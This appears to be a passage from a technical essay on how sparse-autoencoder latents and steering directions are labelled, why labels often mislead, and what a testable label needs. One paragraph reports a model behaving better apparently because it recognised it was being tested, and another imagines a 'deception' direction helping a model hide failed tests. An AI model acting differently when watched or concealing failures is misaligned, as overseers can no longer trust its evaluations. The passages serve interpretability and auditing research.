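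### Does the label matter if control works?

An engineer might say that none of this matters as long as steering gets rid of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team come fairly close to this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), where they argue for judging interpretability research by its results on objective tasks instead of pursuing a complete account of how models work. They have some reason to be wary of interpretable parts. They had expected classifiers built from a few SAE latents to hold up better on unfamiliar data than other classifiers, because people could interpret them, and by and large this turned out to be false. (That could mean that good labels are less useful than people hoped, or that many of the labels were bad.)

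The engineer's position is a strong one for suppressing a known behaviour on known inputs, because the label is irrelevant to that task. Shadish and colleagues point out that children learn to turn on a light long before they know anything about circuits. Suppose a company's chatbot insults customers who write in with a certain kind of complaint. The company subtracts 10v, tests the chatbot on new complaints of the same kind, and checks that its answers are still useful. Subtracting 10v lowers the hostility score by 6 in the worked example, whatever the company calls v.

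But, as Shadish and colleagues go on to say, explanations become useful when the switch stops working and a new bulb doesn't help, or when somebody needs light where there is no switch. If the company now wants the chatbot to handle refunds, its tests on complaints don't show whether the fix works for fraud, and the only reason to expect that it would was the name "malice". Retraining can also change what a direction does. After Li and colleagues trained their model further on the maze, removing outcome directions at three layers narrowed the gap between its responses to good and bad news by 19%, compared with 2% before the extra training.

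The pragmatic approach also depends on choosing a task that tracks what people care about. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review broadly sympathetic to the DeepMind team, objects that the team never explains how a researcher would notice when a task has stopped doing so. An accurate label can help, because anyone who knows that v affects tone can predict that a hostility score will stop tracking harm once the model learns to do harm politely.

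Even the DeepMind team's leading example depends on a label. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, it measured a 0% rate of misalignment, apparently because the model could often tell that it was being tested. Researchers subtracted an "evaluation awareness" vector, and the rate rose to about 8%. If the vector represented only evaluation awareness, subtracting it revealed misbehaviour that the model had avoided because it recognised the tests. If the vector also represented some ordinary caution, subtracting it may have caused part of the misbehaviour. Steering changed the rate either way, but the auditors wanted to know how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the 8% rate measures that only if the label is right.

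## How are latents labelled automatically, and how often are the labels wrong?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use a typical procedure for labelling latents automatically:

1. Run the model over a large collection of text and record where the latent fires.
2. Collect up to 15 passages on which it fires most strongly.
3. Show them to GPT-4o-mini and ask for a short description, such as "sentiment terms".
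4. Give the description to another copy of GPT-4o-mini, along with 50 passages that activate the latent at varying strengths and 50 random ones that don't. The copy guesses which passages activate the latent, and the score is the proportion it gets right.

Random guessing would score 0.5. Researchers call the method in step 4 *detection*. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternatives. In *fuzzing*, the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the latent fires on those tokens. In *simulation*, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model uses the label to predict how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. Simulation is the most demanding test of the three, but it takes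 a lot of compute.

A label can score well on one method and badly on another. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a latent in Gemma 2 9B whose label scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Another label scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The judge accepted the right tokens when they were highlighted, but didn't predict that the latent would fire in those passages.

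### Reading only the strongest examples

Suppose a latent fires on 10,000 passages in some collection. The labelling model sees the 20 strongest, all of which describe somebody telling a lie, and writes "deception". Of the other 9,980 passages, only 15% have anything to do with deception. The number that fit the label is

20 + 0.15 × 9,980 = 1,517

so the label's precision, meaning the share of the latent's firings that fit it, is about 15%. Anyone who checks the label by rereading the 20 passages will think it is perfect. In a random sample of 20, about three would have fitted, and the chance of all 20 fitting would have been about 3 in 10¹⁷.

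Weak firings can contribute more in total than strong ones because there are many more of them, even though each adds less of the decoder vector, which the SAE scales by how strongly the latent fires. If the top 20 passages fire at strength 10 and the other 9,980 fire at strength 1, the top 20 contribute 200 in total and the rest contribute 9,980.

An early SAE paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), measured this bias. Labels scored significantly lower on random fragments of text than on a mix of random and top-activating fragments, although SAE latents still scored higher than the other kinds of direction tested.

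Detection can catch this mistake if the test passages come from the whole range of activation strengths. In the example, a judge who applied the label "deception" perfectly would accept 7.5 of the 50 activating passages on average and reject all 50 random ones, for a score of 0.575, barely better than guessing. If the 50 activating passages all came from the top of that range, the score would be close to 1.

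Detection is much worse at catching labels that are too broad. Suppose that a different latent activates only on lies in detective stories, which make up 10,000 passages out of a million, and that its label is also "deception". Another 20,000 passages involve deception, such as scams, spy novels and political scandals, but don't activate the latent. These are the passages that would expose the label, but they are only about 2% of the non-activating passages, so a random sample of 50 contains about one of them. The judge therefore gets 99 out of 100 right, even though the latent doesn't activate on two thirds of all the passages about deception.

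### How many labels fail?

A stricter test is to write new text from the label and see whether the latent fires. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had a language model write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't. A label passed if the first five activated the latent more on average than the other five. For SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, public labels from the online database Neuronpedia passed about 57% of the time. Labels for individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct passed 85.6% of the time.

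A label can fail this test without being false, because five sentences can easily miss a narrow trigger. But an experimenter who writes test prompts based on the label will run into the same problem.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) assessed the labels of 16,384 latents from Gemma 2 9B. Each latent came with labels from three language models and 20 passages from across its range of activation strengths. Three interpretability researchers reached final verdicts by hand on about 90 latents each, and the team used a classifier to extend those judgements to the rest. By this method, between 45% and 51% of the latents were well explained.

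That figure is rough, because the classifier was unreliable. Kim and colleagues compared the experts' and the classifier's judgements with a reference set of 233 latents, which one of the team had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier between 0.23 and 0.29. The latents that the experts judged by hand don't give a reliable figure either, because the software picked many of them for being difficult.

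All three experts attributed most of the failures to latents that fired on passages with no visible pattern. A better labelling model wouldn't have helped, because there was nothing coherent to describe. Label scores didn't reliably identify these latents. When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with simple score thresholds, 58% of the patternless latents in the reference set were classified as well explained.

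A label can fit everything a latent fires on and still miss an exception. One expert found a latent that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own latent. The label "words beginning with 'sta'" is therefore wrong about one of the most common such words. If a "deception" latent had a similar exception, an auditor could overlook a fraud that activated a different latent.

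### What makes a latent fire and what it does

Researchers who steer a model need to know how a latent affects the output, but several studies found that labels based on the text that activates a latent are a poor guide to its effect.

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues reported an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT, in which, as Jørgensen and Hansen recount, a neuron's apparent meaning varied with the dataset researchers used to look for it. In 2023, Huang and colleagues examined labels that Bills and colleagues had produced for neurons. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Huang's team found that the neurons had no causal influence on the concepts named in their labels. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) cites Durmus and colleagues (2024), who steered latents connected with social and political bias, as evidence that what activates a latent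 can differ from what it causes.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried writing labels from the output instead. Their cheapest method projects the latent's decoder vector d onto the vocabulary:

w = W · LayerNorm(d)

Here W is the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for every possible next token, and LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before that. The vector w shows which tokens the latent would promote or suppress if it acted directly on the output. A language model writes a label from the 50 tokens with the highest values in w and the 50 with the lowest. A second method clamps the latent to a high value on random texts and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

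To compare the labels, researchers steered the model with the target latent and with two random latents, then asked a judge which of the three sets of texts matched the label. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time. For Gemma 2 2B, the judge was correct 49.2% of the time with input descriptions, 56.5% with vocabulary descriptions, and 54.9% with descriptions based on token changes. If the judge guessed at random whenever it didn't recognise the effect, it recognised the effect from 24% of the input descriptions and 35% of the vocabulary descriptions. Combining both kinds of information worked better than using either alone, but even with the better labels, the judge often chose the wrong texts.

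They also read the input and vocabulary descriptions of 100 latents. The two were similar for 41%. For 23%, the vocabulary description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. In one example, a latent fires on sentences about business and competition and promotes words about war, which suggests phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear connection. Mismatches are probably more common among all latents, since this sample included only descriptions that had passed both of their tests.

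There is also a general reason why watching a latent fire can't always determine what steering it will do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write the model's output as a function F(h) of its activation h. Ordinary prompts reveal F only at the activations that those prompts produce. Let h₁ be one of these activations, let ζ be a vector perpendicular to all the differences between them, and define

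G(h) = F(h) + ζ·(h − h₁)

F and G agree on every observed activation, but pushing the activation by αd changes G by αζ·d more than it changes F. If d has any component outside the span of the observed differences, we can choose ζ to give this extra term any size and sign. The same observations are therefore compatible with steering that raises the output, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

This argument is strongest when there are few prompts. Guo and colleagues compared groups of at most eleven, so nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside the observed differences. A large collection of text would cover many more directions. Researchers with access to the model's weights can also avoid the problem by computing the gradient of F, which directly gives its response to small pushes.

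Guo and colleagues zeroed individual latents in four combinations of model and SAE. When this had some effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would go up or down 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for a linear fit to the latent's activations. The linear fit did worse than chance, presumably because it used only the last token and so predicted no change for latents that fired earlier. In one example, they gave Gemma 2 9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the latent that their activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while zeroing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the latents with the highest activation statistics aren't the best ones to steer with.

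Arad and colleagues measure the two roles separately. Both of their scores start from the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder vector most favours. The *input score* is the proportion of the latent's top-activating tokens that are among those 20. For the *output score*, they steer the latent strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) p

where r and p are the rank and probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it.

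One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Steering strongly with it made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. In a sample of latents from every layer, high input scores were mostly in early layers and high output scores mostly in late ones, and few latents scored high on both.

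"Primary" is a good label for what the first latent detects but a misleading one for its effect, because steering makes the model respond as though it had just read the word. Similarly, raising a latent correctly labelled "deception" might make the model warn the user about a liar. A researcher who expected the model itself to start lying would then conclude that the latent had failed.

### Did the latents fail, or the labels?

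In 2025, Wu and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods on which SAEs did badly. A judge model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for whether it includes the target concept (c), follows the user's instruction (i) and is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The overall score is zero if any rating is zero. Arad and colleagues reproduce the original results for two layers of Gemma 2 9B, where SAE latents scored 0.191 and 0.140. LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, scored 0.602 and 0.580, and prompting the model to include the concept scored over 1.

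The judge uses the latent's label to rate the concept, so a wrong label can lower the score. For example, a latent might reliably make the model talk about baseball but have the public label "numerical records". The judge would find no numerical records in the answers and give an overall score of zero. With the label "baseball", the same answers might score 1.5.

Arad and colleagues thought the problem was the choice of latents. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, removing latents with low output scores raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer (86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at the other (21%). They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, but that comparison uses AxBench's original figures, which the unfiltered rerun had already beaten. The filtered average also leaves out concepts whose latents failed the filter, so it doesn't show that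 SAEs can steer towards those concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports, where users tag their posts with topics like "baseball". For each latent, they measured the fraction of a post's tokens on which it fired, and treated the latent as predicting a tag when this fraction passed a threshold. They then looked for the tag that each latent predicted best, using the score

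2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts that have the tag and activate the latent, FP is the number that activate it without having the tag, and FN is the number that have the tag but don't activate it. With w = 1, this is the standard F1 score. Jørgensen and Hansen made w larger for common tags, and under their settings it is about 10 for a tag that appears on 1% of posts.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball". Latent A fires on 90 of the baseball posts and 90 others, while latent B fires on 50 of the baseball posts and one other. Their standard F1 scores are similar, at 0.64 and 0.66. With the heavier weight, A's score falls to 0.16 and B's only to 0.62. The method therefore ranks latents higher if they rarely fire on the wrong posts, even if they miss many of the right ones.

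They discarded rare tags and latents with output scores below 0.001, then steered Gemma 2 9B with the 50 best matches. On several forums, the overall AxBench scores were about as good as LoRA's, though still below prompting's. The ratings for including the concept were particularly good, almost as high as prompting's. For comparison, 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as in the original benchmark.

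Better labels can't take credit for all of this, because the comparison changed several other things:

- **Output scores:** the pipeline removed latents that were unlikely to affect the output. This explains little of the gain, since leaving out the filter made performance only modestly worse.
- **Choice of latents:** when the judge used the old Neuronpedia labels for both groups, the pipeline's latents still did better than random ones, even without the output-score filter. A latent that closely matches a human tag is probably cleaner than average.
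- **Strength:** Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength for each latent, while AxBench had used one setting for all of them.
- **Simplicity:** prompting also did better with the new labels, which suggests that one-word topics are easier to write about.

To isolate the effect of relabelling, we would need to keep the latents and the steered texts the same and change only the label that the judge sees. Given the existing results, some of the failures on AxBench were likely due to wrong labels, but we can't tell how many. The judge probably also made some mistakes. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered an "ornithology" latent and asked for the history of Walt Disney, the model described him as a mousey-looking bird who grew up alongside finches and sparrows. The judge scored this answer zero on whether it included the concept.

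Surprisingly, the new labels predicted the effects of steering even though they came from the posts that activated each latent. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' finding that activations are a poor guide to which latents steer well. One possible explanation is that the tags are topics. A passage about baseball usually continues with more baseball, so a latent that detects the topic can also help the model to continue it. That wouldn't necessarily apply to "deception", because a lie in a text is often followed by somebody finding out about it. The method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct well, so the result may not carry over to other models.

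### Labels for random networks

Papers often use average label scores as evidence that a method has found interpretable parts of a model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, reports an average score of 0.866 for neurons in its new architecture, compared with 0.565 for neurons in a small conventional model. One way to test this evidence is to compute the same scores for a network that has learned nothing.

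Heap and colleagues took Pythia, a family of open models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on the resulting activations and labelled 100 latents from each SAE. The random models were useless at predicting text, but in many settings their latents got fuzzing scores similar to those from the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. The scores dropped to near chance only when each token got a new random vector every time it appeared.

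The likely reason is that a random network still treats the same word in much the same way each time. An SAE can therefore find a latent that fires on "station", for which "the word 'station'" is a correct label. Latents from the random models tended to fire on only one or a few different tokens, whereas those from the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The labels correctly described patterns that were in the text before the model had learned anything. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) similarly argues that these scores measure the quality of an explanation and can't distinguish genuine latents from spurious ones.

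Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, they kept each decoder vector's cosine similarity to its random starting vector at 0.8 or above. The latents' average detection score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. They conclude that such scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

The conclusion is right, but this comparison is less damning than it looks. If r is the random starting vector and c is a meaningful direction perpendicular to it, the SAE is free to learn

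d = 0.8r + 0.6c

This vector has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with c, while two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The SAE could therefore still learn a lot about c. More importantly, a detection score depends only on the encoder, which was trained as usual, so restricting the decoder unsurprisingly barely changed the score.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a better test of the labels, in which they froze the encoder at random values and let the SAE learn only the firing thresholds and the decoder. About 30% of the latents still scored above 0.7. That is far worse than a normal SAE, so the scores do partly reflect what the encoder has learned. But a researcher who searched tens of thousands of these random latents for safety-relevant names would have many high-scoring labels to choose from.

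The restricted decoder result is the more worrying one for steering. A researcher could pick a latent with a label score of 0.88, clamp it to ten times its maximum activation and steer the model along a mostly random vector. The label score would not reveal the problem, because replacing the decoder vector after training would leave the score unchanged.

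## What if one direction carries several concepts?

Most labels name a single concept, whether a person or a language model wrote them. But a direction can carry several concepts, or only part of one. A label can then fit most of the texts a researcher looks at and still be a poor guide to what steering along the direction will do.

### Why concepts share directions

Concepts can look mixed even when the model stores them separately. Shi and colleagues describe two concepts stored along perpendicular directions, each aligned with its own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both concepts, although the concepts are still perpendicular and as easy to separate as before. So when a neuron is *polysemantic*, meaning it responds to several unrelated things, researchers may just be reading along the wrong axis.

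Superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, causes mixing that no rotation can remove. If d unit vectors share m dimensions and d is larger than m, at least one pair must have a dot product whose size is at least

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

For a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.0156, which is also the typical overlap between two random directions. These small overlaps add up when many concepts are present. If 300 concepts are present at strength 1 and the overlaps have random signs, the reading for an absent concept will typically be off by √300 × 0.0156, or about 0.27. Strong steering causes larger errors. Pushing by 50 along one direction moves the reading for a typical other concept up or down by about 0.8, nearly as much as adding that concept to the text or removing it would.

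An SAE is supposed to undo this mixing by giving each concept its own latent, but training instead rewards it for reconstructing activations with as little firing as possible. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that when two factors often occur together, sparsity favours a single latent for both. For example, if malice and a menacing tone nearly always appear together in the training text, the SAE may never separate them.

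### Latents that split

Larger SAEs tend to split a broad latent into narrower ones. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) cites an example from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where one "San Francisco" latent in the smallest SAE became two in the next size up and eleven in the largest. The general latent can disappear when this happens. An SAE might then have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation, even if punctuation is the category the model uses.

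Splitting needn't reflect a finer distinction in the model, either. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with only two underlying clusters. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a better combination of reconstruction and sparsity than the best dictionary of two latents.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, show how splitting can separate a latent's firing from its effect. They measure how similarly two latents fire by

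E[fᵢ fⱼ] / √(E[fᵢ²] E[fⱼ²])

where E is the average over inputs. Suppose a broad latent splits into four that share its decoder vector, with each accounting for a quarter of its squared activation on separate inputs. The similarity between the broad latent and each part is √(1/4) = 0.5, and between any two parts it is 0, because they never fire together. A labelling model could reasonably give the four parts four different names. But steering with any of them adds the same vector, so the names can't describe four different effects. The reverse is also possible: two latents can fire in exactly the same places and have perpendicular decoder vectors, in which case they would earn the same label but could steer differently.

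Ronge and colleagues ran into both problems when they tried to replicate Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1 8B. The basic results held up. One "coffee" latent in layer 18 fired on coffee-related text in English, German and Japanese, and steering with it changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. But the same layer had four other latents with coffee in their labels. For each of the five, they chose ten terms that fitted its label, then measured how strongly all five latents fired on those terms. The matching latent fired most strongly on only two of the five lists, when random guessing would average one. (The labels are partly to blame. It is hard to think of words that fit "coffee and coffee-related experiences" but not "coffee and its cultural significance".)

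They also found three latents, in layers 6, 19 and 29, that are all labelled "references to coffee" but fire differently and have different effects. The one in layer 29 fires on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When they steered against it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Steering exposed the wrong label only because the test included a sentence about a funeral.

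### Latents with gaps

A latent can also fail to fire on part of its own concept because a narrower latent fires there instead. Researchers call this *absorption*. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a latent for female names that does not fire on "Lily" because another latent is specific to "Lily". The latent for words beginning with "sta" that did not fire on "state" fits the same pattern.

Shi and colleagues set out an argument by Chanin and colleagues for why training favours absorption. To see how it works, let w₁ be a direction for deception and w₂ a perpendicular one for phishing, which is a kind of deception. Activations are 0 on honest text, w₁ on most lies, and w₁ + w₂ on phishing emails. Two dictionaries reconstruct all of these perfectly:

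| | Decoder vectors | Firing on most lies | Firing on phishing | Total firing on phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | w₁ and w₂ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Absorbed | w₁ and (w₁ + w₂)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and √2 | 1.41 |

Training penalises total firing, so it favours the second dictionary. That dictionary's first latent would probably be labelled "deception", because everything it fires on is a lie. If an auditor clamps that latent to zero while the model writes a phishing email, nothing changes, because the latent wasn't firing. The auditor then wrongly concludes that deception plays no part in the email. Projecting out w₁ would have changed the activation from w₁ + w₂ to w₂.

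"Phishing" correctly describes when the second latent fires, but the latent's decoder vector contains equal amounts of phishing and general deception. Steering with it could make a model dishonest about many subjects unrelated to email.

### What changes with strength

Some concepts need more than one direction even when the SAE isn't at fault. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each later day is about 51 degrees further around, the reading along Monday's direction is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, which isn't enough to tell them apart.

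Steering towards one day can also produce another. Thursday is at about (−0.90, 0.43). A push of 0.8 towards Monday leaves it nearest to Wednesday, a push of 1.4 leaves it nearest to Tuesday, and it takes a push of about 2 to reach Monday. Someone who tried only 1.4 would think they had found a "Tuesday" direction.

Ronge and colleagues report some similar detours. Without steering, Llama completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. Steering with a "tennis" latent changed the answer to soccer at strength 1 and tennis at strength 2. A latent for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at strength 5, but tea came first at 6 and 8. Perhaps sports and drinks have some geometry like that of the weekdays. But Ronge and colleagues describe their evidence as examples and show only one completion at each strength. Almost any small disturbance might switch a model from baseball to soccer, and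 ruling that out would require many samples steered with a random direction.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* tests steering strength more systematically, mainly on two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. One Qwen latent was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it fired on answers that opened with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked the model eight questions, such as "Are you sentient?", twelve times each at five strengths. For scale, the activations they steered had an average length of about 1,577 on their test prompts. They counted an answer as intact if it never repeated a five-word sequence and had a reasonably varied vocabulary.

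| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 0% |

At +500, the model took on a contemplative voice and, in one answer, described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Words typical of this voice rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. The model also gave fewer disclaimers than before, whereas raising a latent that simply produced disclaimers should give at least as many.

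The last column weakens the result considerably. At +500, only 12 of the 96 answers were intact, and most of the others repeated the same phrases. The usual automatic check, which looks for patterns such as one word repeated six times in a row, flagged none of the answers at +500. At +1000, no answers were intact, so the absence of disclaimers there is weak evidence about the latent. A model stuck repeating itself is unlikely to write disclaimers, whatever the direction represents.

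The results from Gemma are better evidence. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen raised a latent with a similar label by 100 or 200, the disclaimer rate stayed at 97.2%. When they lowered it by 200, the rate fell to 61.1%, and the share of answers in which the model spoke as a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. At that setting, 88.9% of the answers were intact. They describe the new voice as replacing the disclaimer, but every answer used "we", so 61.1% of the answers must have contained both.

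The Qwen latent may carry one concept with too narrow a label, rather than two concepts. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked Claude Opus 4.7 to label it again from unsteered answers, they got descriptions like introspective reflection on personal thoughts and growth. From answers steered at +500, Claude twice gave a label about philosophical contemplation applied to any topic. "Introspective reflection" seems to cover both voices. A model that reflects a little might disclaim having feelings when asked whether it is sentient, while one pushed to reflect a lot might start pondering the nature of thought. The original label was too narrow either way, but the experiment doesn't show that the direction mixes unrelated concepts.

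### Several latents at once

If a model spreads one function over several directions, steering each one separately might not reveal it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen took three Qwen latents, labelled "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". After they subtracted 500 along any one of them, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup or explain how to change a tyre. When they did this for all three together, the model sometimes kept the format of a recipe but filled it with invented codes such as "Vc. 100+".

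Part of the difference is just that the combined push is larger. The dot products between the three unit vectors are −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so their sum has length

√(3 + 2(−0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)) ≈ 1.91

and subtracting 500 along each is a push of about 955. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore compared it with other pushes that disturbed the activations about as much, lengthening them by 50–60% and turning them by a similar angle. An automatic detector counted placeholder text:

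| Intervention on Qwen | Outputs with placeholder text |
|---|---|
| Three latents together, −500 each | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| The philosophy latent alone, −1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| 50 random directions, −1000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |

They also suppressed five other sets of three latents, matched for the size of the combined push, and found no placeholder text in 360 outputs. So the placeholder text seems to depend on which directions they suppressed. The detector matches the kind of codes that appeared in the three-latent outputs, which gives that condition some advantage. But three of the six hits for random directions were ordinary English, such as "fiscal year (FY)".

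The other interventions also did harm. By the usual check for broken text, random directions ruined 8.5% of outputs and the five other sets ruined between 8.3% and 54.2%, compared with 4.2% for the original three. The original three were unusual in the kind of damage they did, not the amount.

On Gemma, raising three latents together by 200 broke 58.3% of answers to unrelated requests, compared with 1.7% for random pushes of equal size. A single latent didn't cause this damage at +200, but it broke 38.9% of answers at +400, which is slightly larger than the combined push. On Llama 3.1 8B, lowering three latents together broke 20.8% of unrelated answers, lowering a single latent by a matched amount broke 12.5%, and random directions broke none. Lowering three latents shrank vocabulary about as much as lowering one. The difference was clearer when latents were raised, as vocabulary fell to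 42% of its normal variety with three and 79% with one. The evidence is good that particular directions matter, but mixed on whether these latents do something together that none does alone.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen go further and call the three latents jointly necessary for writing with real content. Showing that would require removing the latents, but subtracting 500 does much more than remove them. On average, the philosophy latent fired only about 12 units more strongly on introspective answers than on recipes and similar text. If its decoder vector has roughly unit length, the subtraction went far beyond what was needed to remove the latent. Setting the three latents to zero would be a better test of necessity.

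The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. Nobody rated the steered texts by hand for coherence, the largest model has 8 billion parameters, and two of the three SAEs came from base models rather than the chat versions. The labels also came from the study's own prompts, and a broader collection of text might have produced less narrow ones.

### What changes with context

The same push can also have different effects in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this for latents in the middle of Gemma 2 2B. They removed one latent in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed each time. After scaling each change to a vector vᵢ of length one, they averaged the dot products over all pairs of contexts:

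C = (1 / (n(n − 1))) Σ vᵢ·vₖ, summed over i ≠ k

C is 1 if removing the latent always shifts the scores in the same direction. It is near 0 if the shifts are unrelated, but also if half of them are the exact opposite of the other half (−0.11 with ten contexts). Further tests therefore checked for opposite effects, for a few distinct effects, and for effects confined to a few dimensions.

They compared latents tied to fixed information, such as which country a city is in, with latents that support an operation whose content comes from the prompt. In one task, the prompt contains a string of random words, part of the string appears again later, and the model has to supply the word that came next the first time. A latent that helps with this should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another. Such a latent encodes a function rather than a concept, because it does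 the same job each time but no list of favoured words would describe it.

In one SAE, removing nine function latents together cut accuracy on a word-matching task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active latents left it at 93.6% on average. But of 239 function latents (counting a latent once for each task it helped with), only three had one consistent effect on the scores. Another three had effects confined to a few dimensions, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of these categories.

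More surprisingly, the latents for cities and countries were rarely consistent either. Of the 10,632 with enough data, 25 had a single consistent effect. Depending on the SAE, between 14% and 36% had effects with some simpler structure, usually spanning several dimensions.

These numbers don't mean that nearly all labels for effects are wrong. More than half of the city and country latents with enough data also fitted no category, and Hoang and colleagues caution against extending their conclusions to such cases. The measure is strict because it counts every token in the vocabulary. If a shared component has half the length of each effect and the rest is unrelated from one context to the next, C is only 0.5² = 0.25, though a reader might still notice the shared part every time. All the results come from one layer of one small model.

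A direction with a name like "deception" could plausibly serve a function, such as helping the model hide something. It might make "passed" more likely when the tests failed and "available" more likely when the shop has run out. Its effects on words would look inconsistent, even though its role was the same in both cases. To find that role, an experimenter would have to vary what the model was hiding and check whether the effect changed accordingly.

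A latent's activation can also depend on context in ways its label leaves out. Ronge and colleagues found that a latent labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not fire on "coffee" by itself but did fire on "poison" after "cup of". The label "something a person drinks" would have been a better guess.

### What a testable label has to specify

Ronge and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask less about what a latent represents and more about what manipulating it does, and how reliably. The labelling problem remains, because a description of what a latent does also has to cover cases that nobody has tried yet. The description can be tested only if it specifies at least three things.

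- **Strength:** the range over which the effect should appear, compared with how strongly the latent normally fires, and the point at which the text breaks down.
- **Contexts:** the kinds of prompt on which the latent should fire or have its effect, and those on which it shouldn't. For a "deception" latent, this means checking phishing, fraud and bluffing separately in case another latent has absorbed one of them.
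- **Sign:** what happens when the experimenter raises the direction and, as a separate prediction, when they lower it. A standard SAE latent never fires negatively, so the texts it fires on are no guide to what happens when someone pushes the activation below zero.

For the Gemma latent, the label "AI self-disclaimer" might be replaced with a description: "On questions about the model's own interests, the disclaimer rate stays near 97% at steering strengths from 0 to +200. At −200, disclaimers become less common and the model speaks as 'we'. By −400 or +400, the text is repetitive." This description is clumsy, but anyone with the model could check it on new questions.

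Researchers also need to set these limits before running the test, so that they can't explain away a failure. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen looked for other latents that switch a model from one coherent voice to another, they fixed a rule in advance and applied it to 50 Qwen latents and 12,000 outputs. Only one latent met the rule, and its steered answers were strings of words separated by commas. The disclaimer latent that had prompted the search did not meet it. The researchers therefore gave no estimate of how common such switches are.

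## What do contrastive prompts capture besides the intended concept?

A contrastive direction contains every average difference between its two sets of prompts, including unintended ones. Contrastive directions still look safer to label than SAE latents, because researchers choose the name, such as "honesty" or "evil persona", before they write the prompts.

To see why, suppose that an activation is a sum of concept directions uₖ, each multiplied by the strength cₖ with which that concept is present:

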